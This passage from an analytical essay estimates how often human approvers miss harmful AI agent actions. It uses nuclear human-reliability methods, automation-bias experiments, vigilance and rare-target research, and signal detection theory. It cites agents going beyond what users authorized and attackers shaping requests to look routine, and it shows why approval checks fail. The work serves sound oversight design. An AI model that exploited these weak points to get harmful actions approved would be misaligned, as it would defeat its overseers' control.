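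|---|---|---|---|---|
| User working alongside the agent allows each command | Member of a two-person team | 0.5 (0.56) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reviewer reads a long script or code change | Software inspection | 0.47 observed | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Reviewer takes single commands from a queue | Routine check, no written materials | 0.2 (0.29) | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Reviewer compares each request with written rules | Routine check, written materials | 0.1 (0.16) | 2.0 | 4.9 |
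| Reviewer gets a rare request flagged as high-impact | One-off check with an alerting factor | 0.05 (0.08) | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Approver has to test the action before allowing it | Check with active participation | 0.01 (0.016) | 2.4 | 15 |

People are most likely to dispute the first match. A developer who gives an agent a task, follows its explanations and allows each command is in much the same position as the reader in a two-person team. Both see the work through the performer's account of it, and both share the performer's goal of finishing the job. The handbook's 0.001 for checks that affect the checker's safety is too low here. The developer's own files are at stake, which ought to make them careful, but a lost code branch is not comparable to a live electrical circuit. The two approval experiments described earlier, with miss rates of about 0.40 and 0.86, also rule out anything close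 to 0.001.

The entry for routine checks better fits a reviewer who takes requests from a queue, because they did not write the task and have no half-finished work waiting on the answer. Whether they have "written materials" is debatable, since the command itself is written and the handbook's 0.1 also covers checking written lists and procedures for accuracy. The argument for 0.2 is that the reviewer has nothing to compare the command with. If a document states which tables the agent may change and which addresses it may email, the reviewer can look for a mismatch, and 0.1 becomes defensible. A general policy telling people to watch for risky actions is not specific enough for this comparison.

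The 0.1 error rate for checking a written procedure also fits plan approval, but only for dangers that the plan mentions. If the plan reads "clean up the old records" and the agent later deletes current ones, the user could not have caught the error by reading the plan, so the loss belongs under coverage or visibility.

For code changes, the handbook would give an error rate of 0.1 if the reviewer has a specification, while the software inspections give 0.47. The observed rate of 0.47 is the better starting point because it comes from people reading software, whereas the handbook's figure is an estimate for people looking at valves.

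The 0.05 for flagged requests applies only if flags are rare and the software flags the harmful action. Reviewers stop noticing a red banner that appears on every prompt. Suppose a payment tool flags transfers above $10,000, and half of the expected harm from bad transfers comes from smaller ones. The reviewer still sees the smaller transfers, but as routine requests. With the means from the table, m is then 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.29, or about 0.19.

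Active checks include running the command in a test copy, counting the records that a deletion would remove, and phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details. The low error rate applies only if the approver must complete the check before approving. A button that opens the script isn't enough, because the approver can ignore it. In the practitioner survey *Let the Agent Do It?*, only about a third of respondents said they look at the file that a request names.

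At q = 0.6, the factors range from 1.4 for the least favourable approvals in the table to 2.4 for the most favourable, so choosing the wrong row has a limited effect. At q = 0.95, they range from 1.7 to 15, so a team with high coverage should also calculate the result for the neighbouring rows. If those results would change its decision about deploying the agent, the team needs measurements before it can rely on the approval step.

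### The case against trusting human checks

All of this assumes that human checks have error rates stable enough to look up. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, give good reasons to doubt this. The consultancy they work for reviewed the safety-critical checks of a UK nuclear operator, whose records linked a large proportion of human failures to checking. They argue that people in hazardous industries trust such checks without evidence that the checks work. They found no evidence on how well the nuclear industry's standard checking techniques achieve the required reliability, and the research they cite on double-checking medicines was inconclusive.

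The researchers found that two-person checks at the operator had become a superficial routine. People paid less attention and rarely appraised the work, and some assumed that somebody else would spot any error. Staff also came to take other safety-critical checks less seriously. If approvals of agent actions work the same way, hundreds of pointless prompts could make people worse at judging the few that matter.

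Watson and Sides also distinguish work as intended from work as performed. They imagine two pairs of operators who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. In one pair, each person does the full check separately, at a different time, while in the other, one person does the check and the colleague watches. Both pairs depart from the written procedure, the first for the better and the second for the worse. An assessor who read only the procedure would give both the same miss rate.

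This is a serious problem for matching approvals to rows, because an assessor usually learns about the approval process from a document. One repair is to allow for approvals that involve no check at all. Let w be the share of harmful requests that the approver allows without looking, and m₀ the miss rate for the rest. Then

m = w + (1 − w) × m₀

THERP's figures would make w very small. In the reactor example, Bell and Swain put the chance that a supervisor fails to carry out a plant policy at 0.01. But about a fifth of the respondents to *Let the Agent Do It?* said they approve by default. If a fifth of harmful requests reached such people, the mean of 0.29 for a queue reviewer would become 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.29, or 0.43. An assessor who makes this allowance shouldn't add another for habit, because both would count the same careless approvals.

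This objection doesn't show that checks are useless. Watson and Sides report only a lack of evidence that checks are effective, and the software inspectors did find about half of the faults. Watson and Sides still want to keep checks, and they recommend modelling a check's reliability with human reliability analysis, comparing the claimed figure with what people achieve, and finding out the reason for any shortfall.

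Their account of a good check also supports the ranking of the handbook's values, if not the exact numbers. When a check needs to be independent, they want the checker to work at a different time and place from the performer and to use different sources of information. They also want the checker to know which failure to look for. A reviewer who queries the database before allowing a deletion has an independent source, unlike a user who reads the agent's own explanation and clicks "allow".

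A starting rate of 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for any approval that takes only a click, whatever the company's policy requires. An assessor who uses 0.2 or less should have watched approvers at work, or have logs showing that they open the files, consult the rules or run the tests that the lower value depends on.

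## Correcting for the approver's reliance on the agent

Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and an engineer doing the same tasks by hand would make a comparable mistake 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates to estimate that a harmful action gets past both of them once in 10,000 tasks is correct only if their errors are independent. In practice, tasks that confuse an agent often confuse people too, and an engineer who approves a proposal starts from the agent's answer instead of the original problem.

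Swain and Guttmann use an example with two valves to show how much treating errors as independent can understate risk. An operator has to reopen both valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. The operator forgets a valve of this kind 1% of the time. Because the valves are next to each other, an operator who forgets one is certain to forget the other. The chance of forgetting both is therefore 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two probabilities. Swain and Guttmann call complete independence between a worker and the person checking the work "most unusual".

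Multiplication still works if the second number is m, the chance that the approver misses the error *given that the agent has made it*. The problem is deriving m from the approver's own error rate.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

THERP starts from a basic error probability, p, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing else influences them. For an approver, p is the chance of judging a harmful command safe when no agent has proposed it, for example in a written test. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for how far to move p towards 1. The risk reduction factors below assume that every harmful action waits for approval, every prompt shows the danger and every refusal stops the action.

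| Level | Miss rate m | m if p = 0.1 | Factor | m if p = 0.01 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.06 | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula. With d for the degree of dependence, it is

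m = d + (1 − d) × p

where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. An approver with d = 1/2 behaves like someone who takes the agent's word half the time and judges for themselves the other half. The formula has the same shape as the earlier one for approvers who allow requests without looking, where w was the share of harmful requests they wave through. An assessor who has already put those people into w shouldn't count them again in d.

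Since m can't fall below d, the risk reduction factor can't rise above 1/d, which is 20 for low dependence, 7 for moderate and 2 for high. At high dependence, replacing an approver who would miss one harmful command in ten with an expert who would miss one in a thousand only raises the factor from 1.8 to 2.0. Keeping the weaker approver but reducing dependence from high to low raises it to 6.9. So once p is reasonably small, the level of dependence affects the factor far more than p.

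Coverage limits how much the approval step can reduce risk. If only 60% of expected harm comes from actions that wait for approval and p is 0.1, the step reduces expected harm by a factor of 2.2 at zero dependence and 1.4 at high dependence.

The handbook's values for human checkers already include ordinary trust between colleagues, so they are not values of p. For a reviewer taking single commands from a queue, the mean miss rate is 0.29, and it needs correcting only if the reviewer trusts the agent more than they would trust a human colleague. Low dependence would raise the rate to 0.33, and moderate dependence would raise it to 0.39.

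### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann offer only guidelines for judging dependence. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or space, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. They advise analysts who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher one, and to be suspicious of any result in which a worker and a checker almost never fail together. Their chapter is mainly about several tasks done by one person, so applying it to an agent and an approver goes beyond its main subject.

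Their tax return example carries over well, though. A customer gives a tax firm a record of expenses that is wrong but believable. The firm can't detect the error, however good its accountants are, because its calculations depend completely on what the customer supplied. If the customer also prepares a separate return, the customer's arithmetic errors are independent of the firm's.

Suppose the customer works alone and checks the return afterwards. Adding up a column the same way as before gives high dependence. Adding it from the bottom up gives low dependence, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the customer waits a day, the arithmetic check is essentially independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

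In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, a later paper from Idaho National Laboratory, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) say that dependence comes from a shared mindset, so closeness alone is a poor guide to it. The same crew can do two unrelated tasks in the same room within a minute and still make independent errors. Two crews working months apart can make the same error because both have come to regard a fault as normal. On this account, a second checker who shares the operator's view of the situation is not really independent.

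Good information breaks the dependence between two failures. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that it can come from any source if it changes the person's understanding of what is going on. Information that the person explains away has no effect. Whaley and Kelly also think analysts assume dependence too readily when each failure covers a large piece of work, and that they should have a compelling reason to assume it. Most approvals provide one, because the agent's proposal and the approver's decision rest on the same description of the situation.

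Whaley and Kelly separate slips, where someone understands the situation but does the wrong thing, from mistakes, where the understanding itself is wrong. Only mistakes make the next error more likely. If an agent slips and puts a stray space in a deletion command, but the explanation beside it describes the intended deletion, a careful reader can notice the mismatch. If the agent has confused a live database with a test copy, the command and the explanation match, and both are wrong. An assessor who draws a separate tree for each kind of harm can give a higher level to harms that come from mistakes.

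An agent tidying a customer database might propose deleting 4,000 records as duplicates when most of them belong to different people with the same surname.

If the approver sees only the agent's summary, "removing 4,000 duplicate records", then like the tax firm they have nothing in front of them that could reveal the error, so dependence is complete and m is 1. (If the assessor has already used v to treat this harm as invisible in the prompt, it shouldn't lower c as well.) If the summary reveals the danger, as "removing all customer records" does, the approver can object but still has only the agent's wording to go on, so high dependence seems about right.

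An approver who sees the raw command can notice that it matches records on surname alone, but whether they do depends partly on what they read first. Someone who has just read that the agent is removing duplicates will tend to check that the command removes records, which it does. High dependence is a reasonable choice for a user who has followed the agent's explanations all along. Moderate dependence is easier to defend for a reviewer who knows the database and reads the command without any explanation.

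An approver with separate evidence might count the records that share both a name and an email address, and find 300 instead of 4,000. This approver's dependence on the agent is low but not zero, because the agent's proposal still determined what they thought to check. They might never ask whether deleting a genuine duplicate also deletes the orders attached to it.

| What the approver has | Level | m if p = 0.1 | Factor |
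|---|---|---|---|
| A false but believable summary | Complete | 1 | 1 |
| The command and the agent's explanation | High | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| The command alone, and knowledge of the system | Moderate | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Their own check of the data | Low | 0.145 | 6.9 |

The two middle rows are the least certain. Reasonable people could move either by a level, and confusing one with the other would change the factor more than twofold.

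### How much people rely on AI advice

Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance for decades under the name automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Complacency, a related term, means monitoring a system less closely because one expects it to work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system didn't flag. An approver can make either error, by allowing a command because the agent recommends it or because no warning appeared.

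The older evidence comes largely from aviation, monitoring tasks and medicine. In medicine, a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software leads clinicians to make errors. Language models may make such errors more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the fluent explanations accompanying their advice make it more credible, and cites a 2022 review of about 60 studies that found users tend to adopt AI advice without adequate checking.

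None of this gives a value for d. That takes an experiment in which some people get wrong advice and others get no advice at all. If c is the share who still reach the right answer despite wrong advice, and c₀ is the share who reach it unaided, rearranging the formula for m gives

d = 1 − c / c₀

In words, d is the fraction of people's correct answers that the bad advice destroys.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment that allows this calculation. In a university laboratory, 359 people were given seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either a correct answer or a confident wrong one, at random, with a short justification each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot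 got 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, so d is 1 − 31.5/45.8, or about 0.31. This is between THERP's moderate and high levels.

But this probably understates d for approvals, because participants opened the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, while an approver always sees the agent's proposal. When participants opened it, they followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. If people who skipped the chatbot did as well as the group without one, those who used it got about 19% right, which makes d about 0.6. The true value could be lower, since people may have asked for help mainly with puzzles they would have failed anyway.

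A second experiment with 485 people gives similar figures. Participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 20.4% right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with an unaided baseline of 46.9%, so d was 0.57. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, the two rates fell to 12.1% and 32.6%, and d was 0.63. The time limit lowered accuracy mostly by making people worse at the puzzles, which raises p, and it changed d only slightly. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave added payment for correct answers and immediate feedback, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

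These numbers come from people solving puzzles, which differs from reviewing commands. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people were most inclined to give, whereas approvers aren't inclined to approve every harmful command. Still, these are the most direct numbers available, and they support assuming high dependence when an approver has little to go on besides the agent's own account.

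The results also suggest that approvers' confidence is weak evidence of careful checking. Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Other experiments show reliance in tasks closer to checking, but they had no unaided group, so they can't separate d from p. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people compared greenhouse gas figures with tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" (the researchers had in fact written it) and asked whether it was correct. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognize without applying the definitions on the screen. They spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones.

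Given miss rates of 18%, 23% and 69%, a single m for all harmful requests is probably too crude. Noticing that a command names the wrong folder is like finding a number in the wrong cell. An approver would presumably miss many more transfers that look permitted but break a company rule, because these are more like the definition errors.

Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Approval prompts often make refusing more work than approving too, because approving takes a click, while refusing leaves the user to explain the problem or do the work. Participants with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

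Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's top diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 62%. Because the other group had good AI advice, the gap includes both the loss of that help and the harm from being misled.

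According to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. An approver can quickly check an explanation such as "this deletes the three files listed below", but not one such as "this is safe because nothing else uses the table". An assessor should be slow to assign a lower level of dependence because a prompt contains an explanation of the second kind.

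Relying on an agent that is usually right is often sensible, so the habit is hard to remove. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of human judges who could see output from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, correct. It was difficult to give those judges useful help.

### Where the levels came from

THERP's formulas look more exact than they are. Swain and Guttmann chose the 5%, 15% and 50% steps because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants. They had tried dividing the range into equal quarters, but that put low dependence much too far from zero dependence. They also considered a logarithmic scale but dropped it because it made joint failures look unrealistically rare. They called their values interim and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Yang and Park note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

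*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) proposes a different set. High dependence is halfway between independence and the maximum possible, intermediate is halfway between independence and high, and low is halfway between independence and intermediate. The next table shows the result of each scheme for an approver with p = 0.1, assuming a maximum of 1, with the risk reduction factor in brackets.

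| Level | THERP | Equal quarters | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.145 (6.9) | 0.325 (3.1) | 0.21 (4.7) |
| Moderate | 0.23 (4.4) | 0.55 (1.8) | 0.325 (3.1) |
| High | 0.55 (1.8) | 0.775 (1.3) | 0.55 (1.8) |

An assessor who claims a factor of 6.9 because dependence is "low" therefore relies heavily on a number that two psychologists picked because it looked reasonable. A factor of 1.8 for high dependence is safer because two of the schemes agree on it and the third changes it only slightly.

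#### Negative dependence

None of the five levels covers negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann mention people who take extra care after a mistake, and note that negative dependence can also occur between rival workers. They left it out because the atmosphere in a nuclear plant is normally cooperative and such cases are relatively rare. Herberger and Boring criticize the omission, and their scheme includes negative levels. With p at 0.1, high negative dependence gives a miss rate of 0.05, which doubles the risk reduction factor from 10 to 20.

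Some agent errors might well get more scrutiny during a real task than in a written test, such as a request to email the entire customer list in the middle of formatting a spreadsheet. But there is little evidence that this happens in approvals. The sceptics in the emissions experiment did better than the enthusiasts, though nobody measured how either group would have done without an AI. Participants whose first three AI figures were all wrong were no better at catching later errors than those whose first three were right, but they received no feedback, so many may not have known the figures were wrong. And when an attacker is behind the request, they design the error to avoid looking strange. An assessor should set m below p only if measurements show that it is lower.

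Herberger and Boring also object that THERP can give mathematically impossible probabilities. If one event happens 70% of the time and another happens 4% of the time, the probability of the rarer event given the common one is at most 0.04/0.7, or 0.057, even if the rarer event never occurs without the common one. THERP's formula for *low* dependence already gives 0.088.

This is correct if 4% is the overall frequency of the second event. But Swain and Guttmann define p as the error rate for a task in isolation, which can be lower than the overall frequency if the first event makes the second more likely. The contradiction appears when someone enters an overall rate as p. The same mistake is easy to make with approvals, because a miss rate measured on an agent's real requests already includes the effect of the approvers' reliance on the agent. Using that rate in the formulas would count the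 reliance twice.

#### New estimates from simulator data

Yang and Park made a first attempt to replace the judged values with measured ones. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For each pair of actions they took from the procedure, they counted how many students failed the earlier action and how many of those also failed the later one. They then solved for d, assuming that a student unaffected by the earlier failure would fail the later action one time in 1,000, which is SPAR-H's base value for an action.

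Across eight pairs of actions, d ranged from 20% to 100%. The samples are too small to show that THERP's low and moderate levels are far too optimistic, as these estimates suggest. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, and only one or two students failed both actions. The lowest estimate, 20%, comes from five students who failed the earlier action, one of whom also failed the later one. One of the two estimates of 100% rests on a single student. An estimate as low as 5% could hardly have appeared here, because it would take about 20 failures of the earlier action to produce one joint failure.

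The estimate of 20% also depends on the assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. That looks much too low for some of these actions, which students failed a quarter or a third of the time. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the estimate would fall to 11%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

Their analysis of causes is equally tentative but more relevant to approvals. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the advice to give approvers a separate source of information. It was higher when the two actions involved different kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it. They suggest that such pairs are two stages of one task, so an error in the diagnosis carries over into the action. An agent that diagnoses a fault and an approver who authorizes the repair would be in a similar position.

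#### The regulator's newer model

The NRC has kept the idea of dependence but replaced the five levels with a list of causes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) has the analyst check whether two failures share a function or system, a short span of time, personnel, a location, or a procedure. If they share none of these, they are independent. Dependence is complete only if both tasks use the same procedure, a flaw in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and there is no chance to recover from the flaw between the two tasks.

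An approval can meet all three conditions. Suppose a company's operating instructions list a server as disposable, although it now holds live data. The agent follows the instructions and proposes to wipe the server, and the approver consults the same instructions and agrees. Here m is 1, even though the approver did what the policy requires, and the handbook's value of 0.1 for a check with written materials would be far too low.

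In every other case, the analyst works through the ways the first failure could make the second task harder, such as a mistaken picture of the situation or less time to act. They rule out those that don't apply and rate the rest as low, medium or high. Each rating has a probability, P₁, P₂ and so on, and these combine with the person's basic error probability as

m = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

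With a single cause, this is the same as the formula with d, except that the analyst has to say what produces the dependence. The model can't account for negative dependence, because it only raises the probability of failure. It also assumes that both failures are human, so applying it to an agent and an approver extends it beyond that assumption, as applying THERP to them does.

Naming each cause of dependence lets a team estimate what it would gain by removing it. For example, an approver might have p = 0.1 and two causes of dependence, with illustrative values: the agent's explanation dominates the screen (0.3), and the approver is in the middle of the same task and wants it finished (0.2). Then m is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, and the risk reduction factor is 2. If giving the approver separate evidence removes the first cause, m falls to 0.28 and the factor rises to 3.6. If the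 team instead sends the request to someone outside the task, that removes only the second cause, so m is 0.37 and the factor is 2.7.

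## Correcting for repetition, rarity and time on task

People often use "approval fatigue" for three different effects. Approvers may catch fewer harmful requests because they have been watching for a long time (the vigilance decrement). They may miss harmful requests because such requests are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Or they may have stopped reading the prompts because they have seen so many similar ones (habituation). A developer answering the 200th prompt of the afternoon, after 199 harmless ones, could be subject to all three. The effects still need separate corrections, because a rest might restore vigilance but wouldn't make harmful requests more common.

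### Time on task

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known experiment, air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported each time it jumped forward two positions instead of one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that detection dropped after half an hour and that Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for such work. He also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

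Later work puts the start of the fall somewhat earlier. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the fall typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and that half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

The size of this decline is harder to estimate. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) summarizes a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. On average, people's ability to tell targets from other events fell by 0.71 over a session, measured roughly in standard deviations. An earlier review by John Swets found that when this ability fell significantly, it fell by about 20%, and that much of the drop in detections came from people becoming more reluctant to report a target. Some people may also have stopped looking at the display for a while, which is hard to distinguish from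 a loss of ability in this kind of data.

Few of these experiments resemble approvals. Approval prompts are text and usually arrive slowly, but only four of the 138 conditions combined a slow pace with letters, digits or other symbols. One of the four showed no decline, and the other three averaged 0.78.

There is also good reason to expect less of a decline with approval prompts, because they stay on the screen until somebody answers them. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it. Donald Broadbent, another early vigilance researcher, concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals persist.

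Breast screening is the best real-world test of how time on task affects people who review cases at their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts in England. The share of cancers the experts caught stayed the same over runs of up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, or about two hours of reading at the median speed. Their false alarms fell, and the share of women they called back for further tests dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%. In half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so the researchers could rule out easier cases at the end of a batch as the explanation.

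A Norwegian study found a small decline, with radiologists detecting 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases. In an airport study, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes, though detection showed signs of declining when bags came quickly.

It therefore seems reasonable to make no correction for time on task when prompts wait for an answer. Even the Norwegian decline would only lower a catch rate of 0.50 to 0.475. The laboratory results are more relevant to people who supervise an agent by watching its actions scroll past, and to reviewers who must clear a fast-moving queue, because their work is much closer to Mackworth's clock test.

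### Rarity

The evidence that people miss rare targets is much stronger, and it includes a study of professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where the rate was 50%. Of the 15 cancers the radiologists had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

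The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them *less* careful there, since no patient's health depended on the answer.

Other experiments have varied only the rarity of the target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In most of them, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials in the rare-target condition and in about half of trials in the other. Some targets are rarer still in Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in X-rayed bags. The table includes the game's detection rates from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, converted to miss rates.

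| Who was searching | Targets common | Missed | Targets rare | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory volunteers | about 50% | 10% | usually 2–5% | 30–40% |
| Radiologists | 50% | 12% | about 1% | 30% |
| Airport Scanner players | each above 1% | 8% | each below 0.15% | 73% |

The frequencies in the game are for particular items, not for illegal items as a whole. If approvals work the same way, a reviewer who regularly stops risky deletions could still be very bad at noticing a data leak, because leaks are much rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of these figures, found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered players' detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

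Harmful agent actions are probably at the rare end of this range. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.7% of 4,897 tool calls went beyond what the user had authorized, but the researchers had designed the tasks to tempt agents into doing so. In ordinary work the share could easily be below 1%, and few experiments have tested rates that low.

#### How ability can stay the same while misses rise

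Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose we can write the approver's suspicion of each request as a number. For safe requests, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful requests, it follows the same curve shifted up by d′ ("d prime"), which is the approver's *sensitivity*, their ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones. The approver refuses any request that raises their suspicion above a threshold k, which psychologists call the *criterion*.

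Let f be the share of safe requests that the approver refuses, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then

f = Φ(−k) and c = Φ(d′ − k)

Take an approver with d′ = 2:

- Refusing 16% of safe requests puts the threshold at about k = 1. The average harmful request is one standard deviation above that, so c = Φ(1), or 84%.
- Refusing 3% requires k = 1.88. The average harmful request is now barely above the threshold, so c = Φ(0.12), or 55%.
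- Refusing 1% requires k = 2.33, which is higher than the suspicion that an average harmful request arouses. The catch rate is Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

The approver's ability hasn't changed, but the miss rate has risen from 16% to 63%. If every harmful action waits for approval, the risk reduction factor falls from 6.4 to 1.6. The next table gives catch rates for other levels of ability.

| Safe requests refused | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
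|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 3% | 19% | 55% | 87% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |

Rarity reduces detection less when a danger is easy to recognize. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. Reviewers may likewise still catch a command that plainly wipes a disk, even when such commands are rare.

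But why would anyone raise their threshold when harmful requests become rare? Mostly because it is sensible. With h as the share of requests that are harmful, and K as how many times worse a miss is than a needless refusal, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

k = d′/2 + ln((1 − h) / (h × K)) / d′

If half of all requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero. An approver with d′ = 2 should then set k at 1, which gives the 84% catch rate above. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the errors remain equally bad, k should be about 4.5, and the approver should let through more than 99% of harmful requests.

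A miss is usually much worse than a needless refusal. With one harmful request in 1,000, an approver who refuses 3% of safe requests acts as if a miss were about 170 times as bad. If a miss costs the company $10,000 and a needless refusal costs $5 of someone's time, the ratio is 2,000. The company would then do best if the approver refused about 26% of safe requests and caught 91% of harmful ones. The approver is unlikely to accept that many needless refusals, because they bear most of the interruptions and may bear little of the harm.

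#### Estimating the correction for a real product

An approval rate is almost useless for estimating the catch rate unless it is combined with an estimate of d′. Because harmful requests are rare, the share of all requests that people refuse is close to f. This share probably overestimates f slightly, since people also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives one estimate of d′. Participants with a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of safe ones. In the formulas, f = 8% means k = 1.38, and c = 45% means d′ − k = −0.13, so d′ is about 1.26. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe. If the same people refused only 3% of safe requests in real use, their catch rate would fall from 45% to about 27%, and if they refused 1%, it would fall to 14%. I'd treat these figures as rough because they assume that real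 requests are as hard to judge as those in the experiment.

This calculation needs a false refusal rate, which many published miss rates come without. An assessor can instead lower d′ − k by the amount it fell in the search experiments. It fell by 0.65 among the radiologists, and a rise in misses from 10% to 40% corresponds to a fall of about 1. Software inspectors find 53% of faults when they know there are faults to find, so falls of this size would reduce their catch rate to between 18% and 28% when faults are rare. Nobody has tested that prediction on code reviewers, but it suggests that a miss rate of 0.47 is too low for someone reading long scripts that are nearly always fine.

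#### Rarity can also reduce looking

A higher threshold for reporting a target explains most of the effect of rarity. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shifts were larger in small studies than in large ones, so the average may be exaggerated. Expertise made no detectable difference.

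But people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking work in which they looked at fewer objects. An approver might similarly read the first few words of a long command and stop.

The radiologists' results may partly reflect this. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that d′ fell from 1.8 to 1.4. A change of threshold alone would have raised misses to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The evidence is weak because there were only 50 cancers, but it means that the catch rates in the table above could be too high for rare dangers.

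Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people got feedback after every trial on whether they had been right. In a road hazard task, the effect appeared only with such feedback. A developer who allows commands and sees them work gets this kind of confirmation hundreds of times, and a command that quietly leaks data also appears to work. A reviewer who takes requests from a queue and never sees the results might therefore shift less.

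### Repetition

Habituation differs from a raised threshold because the approver doesn't weigh the request at all. Caldwell and colleagues connect familiarity with the long-documented tendency of people to click through the large majority of security warnings they see. Doctors also often override drug-safety alerts in their prescribing software.

These override rates have the same weakness as approval rates. A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may be right every time if the alerts concern drugs that the patient has taken together for years. A high override rate mainly shows that most warnings don't change what people do, which could be because the warnings are poor.

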